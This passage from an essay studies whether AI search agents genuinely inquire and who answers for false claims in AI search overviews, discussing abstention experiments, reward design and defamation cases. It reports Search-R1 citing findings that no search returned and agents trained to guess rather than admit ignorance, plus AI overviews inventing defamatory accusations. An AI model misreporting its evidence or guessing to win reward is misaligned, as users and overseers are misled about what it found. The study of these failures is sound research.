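Claude Opus 5 opened the document for the correct name in only 58 of 200 runs when the document for the wrong name came first. It never gave the wrong name in those 58 runs, but it did in 43% of the others. It often stopped too early, even though the previews on the results page could reveal that the documents disagreed. Across the ten models, putting the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points, although missing responses make the direction of the effect uncertain for one model. When the models received all the evidence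 at once, nine of the ten showed no detectable effect of order. The weakness seems to lie largely in how the models gathered evidence, though the two tasks also differed in how much evidence they saw.

Agents can also search for too long. Zhou and colleagues found that a version of Search-R1 trained with an additional reward for correct formatting often searched again without discussing the results it already had. It continued until it reached the limit and had to answer. Its accuracy on Natural Questions was still slightly higher than that of the original Search-R1 (48.8% against 48.0%), so rewarding correct answers does not necessarily teach an agent to recognize when it has enough evidence.

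The Curious example is less clear. After finding that Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi, Search-R1 used its third search to look up McComb's location. Jin and colleagues interpret this as the agent verifying its answer, which would fit Falbo's idea that one can inquire into something one already believes. But the agent wrote that it needed to find out "which city and state that is", which it had just read. A second biography would also have been a better check, since a page about McComb was unlikely to show that Spears was born somewhere else.

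### Suspending judgment

The reward that trained Search-R1 makes suspending judgment a losing move. Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess matches the answer key. Then

expected reward for guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and the expected reward for answering "unknown" is 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is better than admitting ignorance. If wrong answers instead cost c points, guessing would have an expected reward of p − c(1 − p), which is positive only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With c = 1, the agent should guess only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with c = 4, only if it is more than 80% likely. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that developers mostly train leading search agents on rewards of 1 or 0, and proposes training that treats abstaining as a legitimate way to finish.

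In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested what agents do when the answer is missing from the search index. They removed the relevant articles from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, so searches returned only passages without the answer. In a second condition, the search tool instead reported that it had found nothing reliable and that the index might lack the information. In a third, the tool worked normally, but the agent was instructed to answer "unknown" if it lacked supporting evidence. The table shows how often agents abstained on 257 questions from Natural Questions.

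| Agent | Irrelevant results | Tool reported finding nothing | Irrelevant results, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0% | 0.8% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4% | 99.6% | 33.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 34.2% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% | 2.7% | 21.4% |

Search-R1 behaved much as one would expect from its reward. When the search tool returned no results, the model increased its searches from 2.9 to 4.6 per question and then answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong answers in this condition, across both of the study's question sets, its reasoning cited a finding that no search had returned. In one run it wrote "I found out that" after four consecutive searches had returned nothing.

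The newest Claude models also rarely abstained, but they could answer more questions from memory. With irrelevant results, Opus 5.5 answered 41.6% of the questions correctly from memory, so about 44% of the answers it gave were right. By the formula above, answering at that rate is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about four-fifths of the reward for a right one. A penalty that small could be reasonable in a quiz, but not for a drug dose. The true accuracy may be somewhat higher, because Chandradevan and colleagues scored answers by matching text and counted hedged answers as wrong.

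Abstaining can also be the best response to conflicting evidence. In Xiao and Yu's three-action test, an agent that read one document supporting each of two names had no good reason to prefer either. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of runs and Opus 5 in 3%. Scoring only correct answers would count GLM-5's abstentions as failures.

Designers can also build suspension of judgment into the system itself. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that reviews its evidence when it runs out of searches. It abstains if important parts of the question still lack support and recent searches have mostly failed to help.

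### Does this amount to inquiry?

The best argument that search agents inquire is that their searches respond to what they find. Search-R1 used the name "Britney Spears" in its second query, so it must have either retrieved the name or already had it from training. Most of the agents in the dead-end test switched to a better lead when one was available. If inquiry means pursuing an answer through steps that depend on earlier findings, many agents inquire.

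That definition is too broad. A program can look up a name in an alphabetical list by checking whether it comes before or after the middle entry, then repeating this with the half that could contain it. Each step depends on the last, but few people would call the program an inquirer. It can't weigh evidence for rival answers or find that its question was a bad one. So the tests of contrary evidence, revision and suspension matter more than the number of searches.

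Marchal and colleagues' definition of an epistemic agent requires only that it pursue epistemic goals and shape the information around it. They distinguish a broad sense of epistemic agency, which is changing what a community knows or how it judges evidence, from a narrow sense, which is reflecting on and questioning one's own beliefs. Friedman's account of inquiry concerns the narrow sense, because having a question open is a matter of one's own attitudes. An agent could therefore meet Marchal and colleagues' definition without inquiring in Friedman's sense.

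A critic can also object that the question belongs to the user, who wants to know when the bridge opened, while the agent merely received some text. Another objection is that training rewarded the agent for matching an answer key, so it never aimed to find out the truth.

The same seems to be true of many human researchers. A council might pay an archivist to find out when the bridge opened. She didn't choose the question and may care only about her fee, but she can still inquire into it. On Friedman's account, it matters whether the question is open for her, not who asked it first. The objection about ownership is therefore weak, unless it means that an agent has no attitudes at all, so no question can be open for it. That objection is serious, but it would apply equally to an agent that chose its own questions.

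The comparison with the archivist is weaker when it comes to reward. She has interests apart from her fee, and she already understood what it means to find something out when she was hired, whereas the agent's reward helped create its habits of searching. But an origin in reward doesn't by itself rule out inquiry. Natural selection favored human curiosity because it helped people survive and reproduce, yet people sincerely want to know things.

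A closer comparison would be an archivist whose client keeps the expected date in a sealed envelope and pays her only if her answer matches it. Since "I couldn't find out" would earn her nothing, she would have good reason to guess once the records ran out. Her search might still have been a real inquiry, but if she then wrote that she had found the date in the minutes, she would be faking its result. Search-R1's reports of findings it never saw are similar, except that there is no evidence it was aware that it hadn't found them.

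The reward therefore matters because of the behavior it produces. Search-R1 can pursue a question through several documents, but it almost never leaves one unresolved, so it fails the test closest to Friedman's idea of inquiry. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 resisted a user's wrong guess, which is some evidence that the question remained open while they searched. In a different test, however, Opus 5 often stopped reading too soon. A defender of the functional view can say that such agents, like people, inquire in some conditions and not in others. Someone who thinks inquiry requires curiosity will want different evidence, because an agent could pass all these tests without wondering about anything.

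## Who answers for a claim drawn from cited sources

Suppose a search system tells a user that Pellow Engineering, an invented firm, bribed a councillor. If the claim is false, Pellow will want someone to answer for it, which can mean three things. Someone who answers for a claim epistemically gives reasons for it when challenged, and retracts it if the reasons fail. Someone who answers for it morally is open to blame and may owe an apology. Someone who answers for it legally can be ordered by a court to pay damages or to stop making the claim.

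The duty to retract a claim, blame for it, and legal liability often fall on the same person, but not always. A historian who took a date from forged minutes, despite being careful, should retract it, though nobody should blame her for the mistake. A man who lies to a stranger about when a bridge opened deserves blame, but he has probably broken no law.

### A bad source, a bad report and a bad combination

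The false claim about Pellow could have arisen in several ways. If a blogger invented the bribe and the system accurately repeated his accusation with a citation, the blogger deserves most of the blame and must defend or withdraw the accusation. The developer trained a model that read the page correctly, but it may be at fault if it trained the model to follow any page. The company that deploys the system chooses which sites to search and whether the answer attributes the accusation to the blogger. That company is more to blame if it keeps showing the accusation after learning that it is false. A user who tells a friend that Pellow is corrupt is making the accusation herself, and she should be ready to explain why she trusts the blog.

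Alternatively, the newspaper may have correctly reported that the police had cleared Pellow of bribery, while the system cited the article for the claim that they had charged the company. The reporter then has nothing to retract, and the citation wrongs her by attributing to her an accusation she never made. Responsibility falls mainly on the developer, which can measure how often its model misreads pages, and on the deployer, which chose to show the answers unchecked. The user could have caught the mistake by opening the article. She bears little responsibility for not doing so if she was only curious, but much more if she was about to cancel a contract with Pellow.

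A system can also draw a false claim from accurate sources. The council's website lists Pellow as a contractor that repaired a bridge in 2024, and a newspaper reports that an unnamed bridge contractor admitted bribery that year. The newspaper meant a different firm, but the system combines the pages and reports that Pellow admitted bribery. Neither author can answer for that claim, because neither made it. Syntheses raised the same difficulty for the relay view. The user could open both pages and still not notice that they concern different firms. The remaining candidates are the developer and the deployer, although nobody at either company saw the sentence before the user did.

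Google both develops and deploys its AI Overviews, whereas an insurer might put another company's model on its website. In that case, the developer can retrain the model if it tends to confuse similar firms, but perhaps only the insurer can remove a bad page from the index or withdraw an answer.

### The system as a spokesman

Many philosophers would say that the company makes the claim through the system by proxy assertion, much as a government makes claims through a spokesman. Butlin and Viebahn deny that current models can assert anything, because nobody can sanction them, but accept that people can use models to generate assertions of their own. Löhr quotes several other versions of the proxy view in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*. Philip Nickel considers it absurd to hold a computer system accountable for an assertion, and places ultimate responsibility on persons or companies,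 or on nobody. Green and Michel hold that language systems perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them.

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google, alleging that an AI Overview called him a convicted sex offender and that a First Nation cancelled his concert after seeing it. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*, he argues that Google would owe punitive damages if a human spokesperson had made the statement on its behalf, and should not owe less because software made it. No court had tested his claims when the article appeared.

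Proxy assertion works best when a company has decided what its system should tell people. An airline that sets up a chatbot to explain refunds has in effect authorized it to state the refund policy. It is less clear what Google has authorized an overview to claim about Pellow, since nobody at Google has any view about the firm. A defender could reply that a newspaper's owner still has to answer for articles about people she has never heard of. The reply is good, but it makes the company answerable because it published the claim, whether or not the system was expressing the company's view.

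### Holding the chatbot itself answerable

Löhr thinks that proxy assertion can't account for conversations with more advanced chatbots. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An assertion creates a commitment to a particular hearer. The speaker owes it to her that the claim is true and that he has a good reason for it.
2. People have no words for what chatbots do except the words for human speech, so they can't help treating a chatbot as having made such commitments.
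3. The company can't take on the commitment behind each output, because it neither controls nor foresees what the chatbot will produce.
4. The chatbot doesn't seem capable of taking on the commitment either.
5. Therefore, people look for someone to answer for the claim and find nobody.

Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. His main example is Alexa 2.0, an imaginary assistant that keeps learning from its owner. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect, because the device is supposed to make mistakes while it learns. Löhr thinks that Amazon would have to answer for a wrong delivery, racist remarks or a device that never improved, but that resenting Amazon for the cold dinner would make no sense. He argues that we must therefore either broaden our notion of responsibility to include some chatbots, which he prefers,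 or conclude that they don't really speak.

The argument fits RAG less well than it fits Alexa 2.0. The weights of a search system don't change as people use it, so its operator can't excuse a false accusation as part of the system's learning about the user. The third premise also requires too much foresight. Google couldn't have predicted the sentence about Pellow, but audits like Xu and colleagues' give it reason to expect that some claims will lack support. A newspaper is likewise responsible for each mistake it prints, even though its editor can't predict which articles will contain one.

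The second premise may be true without establishing who owes what. On Mallory's make-believe view, people treat a calculator's display as an answer, but nobody thinks the calculator owes them an apology when it is wrong. Löhr could say that a conversation is different, because when a user asks a chatbot how it knows something, the chatbot replies and may offer another source or withdraw the claim. This looks like answering for the claim epistemically.

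But a retraction in one conversation doesn't stop the system from making the same claim to the next user, and only the company can retract it for everyone. James Keene is suing Google over AI Overviews that he alleges called him a murderer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that overviews made false claims about him in May 2025 and were still making them in late September 2026, long after he had complained.

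On the instrument view, a model's output is not an assertion, so there is no gap of the kind Löhr describes. A thermometer that reads ten degrees too low has broken no commitment, but its manufacturer may have to answer for selling it. MacIsaac also takes this approach in the lawsuit, arguing that AI Overviews have a defective design.

### Repeating and hosting false claims in US law

In the United States, defamation is roughly a false statement of fact that harms the reputation of a person or company, made to a third party by a speaker who was at least negligent. A public figure must usually also prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

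Under the republication rule, anyone who repeats a defamatory statement can be liable as if they had made it first, even if they name their source. "According to the blog, Pellow bribed a councillor" can therefore pass the attributability test and still be defamatory.

The law makes an exception for fair and accurate reports of official proceedings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Follow-On Libel Case Stemming from President Trump's 2023 N.Y. Civil Fraud Trial* (2026) quotes a June 2026 federal appeals court ruling about a journalist who had reported, from court records, that a man had harassed several women. The man objected that the women were lying. The court held that this did not matter, because the journalist had relayed what courts had said and needed only to describe their documents in a substantially true way.

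Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services much more broadly. It bars courts from treating the provider or user of such a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a forum member accuses Pellow of bribery, Pellow can sue the member but not the forum. The protection does not cover information that the service helped to create or develop.

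Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argue that whether Section 230 protects an AI company depends on the technical details of its system, so they separately analyze systems that only quote, RAG systems and models without retrieval. The statute's wording suggests why courts could treat these differently. If a system quotes the blogger's sentence, he provided the information, and the system resembles a search engine. If it paraphrases him correctly, the accusation came from him but the wording did not, so lawyers could argue either way. If it changes "cleared" to "charged" or confuses two firms, the harmful part came from the system, and the company has a much weaker claim to protection.

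Henderson and colleagues want courts to consider which designs a ruling would encourage. A rule that protected only quotation would favor systems like GopherCite, which can still mislead readers by quoting selectively. They oppose broad immunity for AI companies but also caution against broad liability.

Other sources are more definite. In *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded Hoover Institution discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, the speakers explain why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), from the law firm Katten, describes the *Bouck* ruling, which allowed claims to proceed on the theory that a platform's generative tools can make the platform a creator of unlawful content. Katten adds that other courts need not follow the ruling, which assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

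Section 230 would help defendants most when an AI system repeats a false claim from a web page, but most of the lawsuits don't test that situation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (2026) notes that people who sue over AI output usually claim that the system made up the allegation.

### Lawsuits over claims the sources didn't make

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. It alleges that an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it for deceptive sales practices, and that none of the many sources cited in the overview contained this claim. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), Wolf River alleges that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the company's chief executive explained that the statement was false.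 Its case is stronger than most because it alleges such specific losses and doesn't appear to be a public figure. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota court because Google had missed a deadline for moving it to federal court. The ruling didn't decide who is responsible for the overview, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel lists it as the latest step in the case.

Keene's complaint is also about a citation. It alleges that an overview described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article didn't say so. He had served 17 months for a marijuana offense, according to *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗*, an article in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. On 14 September 2026, the judge accepted two of Google's grounds for dismissing the case, rejected two others and let Keene revise his complaint. He filed the new version a month later.

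German courts have gone further, and in a case reported in June 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for false AI overviews about two publishers. According to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*, when users searched for one of the publishers with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview said the company was known for dubious business practices because it had confused the publishers with other companies. *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, from PPC Land, reports that the court found the answer combined several sources into a structure that none of them had. After the publishers sent Google a formal warning, a search produced much the same answer.

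Google's defense resembled the relay view. It relied on the protection that search engines have when they list other people's content, and denied adopting that content as its own, according to UTS (2026), an Australian university. The court ruled that the overviews were distinct content that Google had created, and ordered it to remove the statements or pay a fine. *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet, court says* (Belanger, 2026) calls the ruling preliminary, and TechHelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* reports that Google plans to appeal.

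The Hamburg Regional Court had reached a similar result in September 2025. It issued an injunction against xAI after its chatbot, Grok, falsely claimed on X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money.

Both German cases involved claims that the courts considered false, but the Munich court's reasoning could also apply when a system accurately repeats a false claim from a web page. If an overview is Google's own content, Google may have to answer for the claims in it, even if a blogger made them first.

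### Whether a citation passes responsibility on

A citation can pass some of the responsibility for defending a claim to the source. If a system writes that a blogger accused Pellow of bribing a councillor, the blogger has to defend the accusation, while the company behind the system has to defend only the claim that he made it. If the system writes "Pellow bribed a councillor [1]", a reader may reasonably think that the company is vouching for the accusation too. If the accusation is false and the source doesn't contain it, the citation adds a second falsehood, about what the source says, and makes the first one more convincing.

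A company might instead argue that a citation makes the reader responsible, since she can check it. Air Canada tried this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket, and linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out applying after travel. Air Canada argued that he could have read the policy, and also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. Air Canada had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

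The ruling is less helpful when the link leads to someone else's website, because a reader may have good reason to trust a newspaper more than a summary of it. But companies design these summaries to save people from reading the sources, and Pew's data suggest that people rarely open them. The argument also overlooks Pellow, who never agreed to depend on users checking citations, even if users agree to do so in return for quick answers.

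Users who pass a claim on are also responsible for it, especially if others rely on them to have checked it. Henderson and colleagues cite *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after one of the lawyers used ChatGPT and they submitted citations to cases that didn't exist. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

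ChatGPT had given the lawyer no working links. If he had used a RAG system that provided them, his failure to open them would have been harder to excuse. A citation can increase the user's responsibility without reducing the company's, because they don't share a fixed amount of it. The First Nation that cancelled MacIsaac's concert publicly apologized, even though he is suing Google over the claim that misled it.

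### Whether disclaimers help

Google's help pages warn that AI responses may include mistakes. A warning like this can correct a reader who thought the system was always right. But if it applies equally to every answer, it is as likely to accompany a true claim as a false one, so it can't help her tell which claims to doubt.

A warning can matter in court because defamation requires a statement that a reasonable reader would take as fact. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings about its accuracy. Bensinger reports in *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?* that the court also noted that the journalist hadn't trusted the claim and had quickly found it was false. The result might have been different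 if the journalist had believed and published it.

In *Starbuck v. Google*, the commentator Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI products accused him of serious crimes. Google made the broader argument that its warnings prevented any reasonable person from relying on the output. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026), a Delaware judge refused in July 2026 to dismiss the case on this ground, because the record didn't show which warnings had reached which users. She also noted that Delaware law, unlike the test Google drew from the Georgia case, doesn't require proof that anyone believed the statement. The ruling only lets the case continue, which Delaware allows if the alleged facts are conceivable. The opinion, published by Delaware Courts, leaves the new questions about AI for later.

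According to World Journal, Google argued in Keene's case that the content of AI Overviews shouldn't count as statements of fact. That argument is hard to reconcile with the company's public claim that AI Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results. Google could try to reconcile them by adopting the instrument view, but then it should publish error rates for different kinds of questions.

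A specific warning would be more useful than a general one. If the answer about Pellow came with a note that the newspaper hadn't named the contractor who admitted bribery, the reader would know what to check before repeating the accusation. But a system that could detect this problem could also leave Pellow's name out of the answer.
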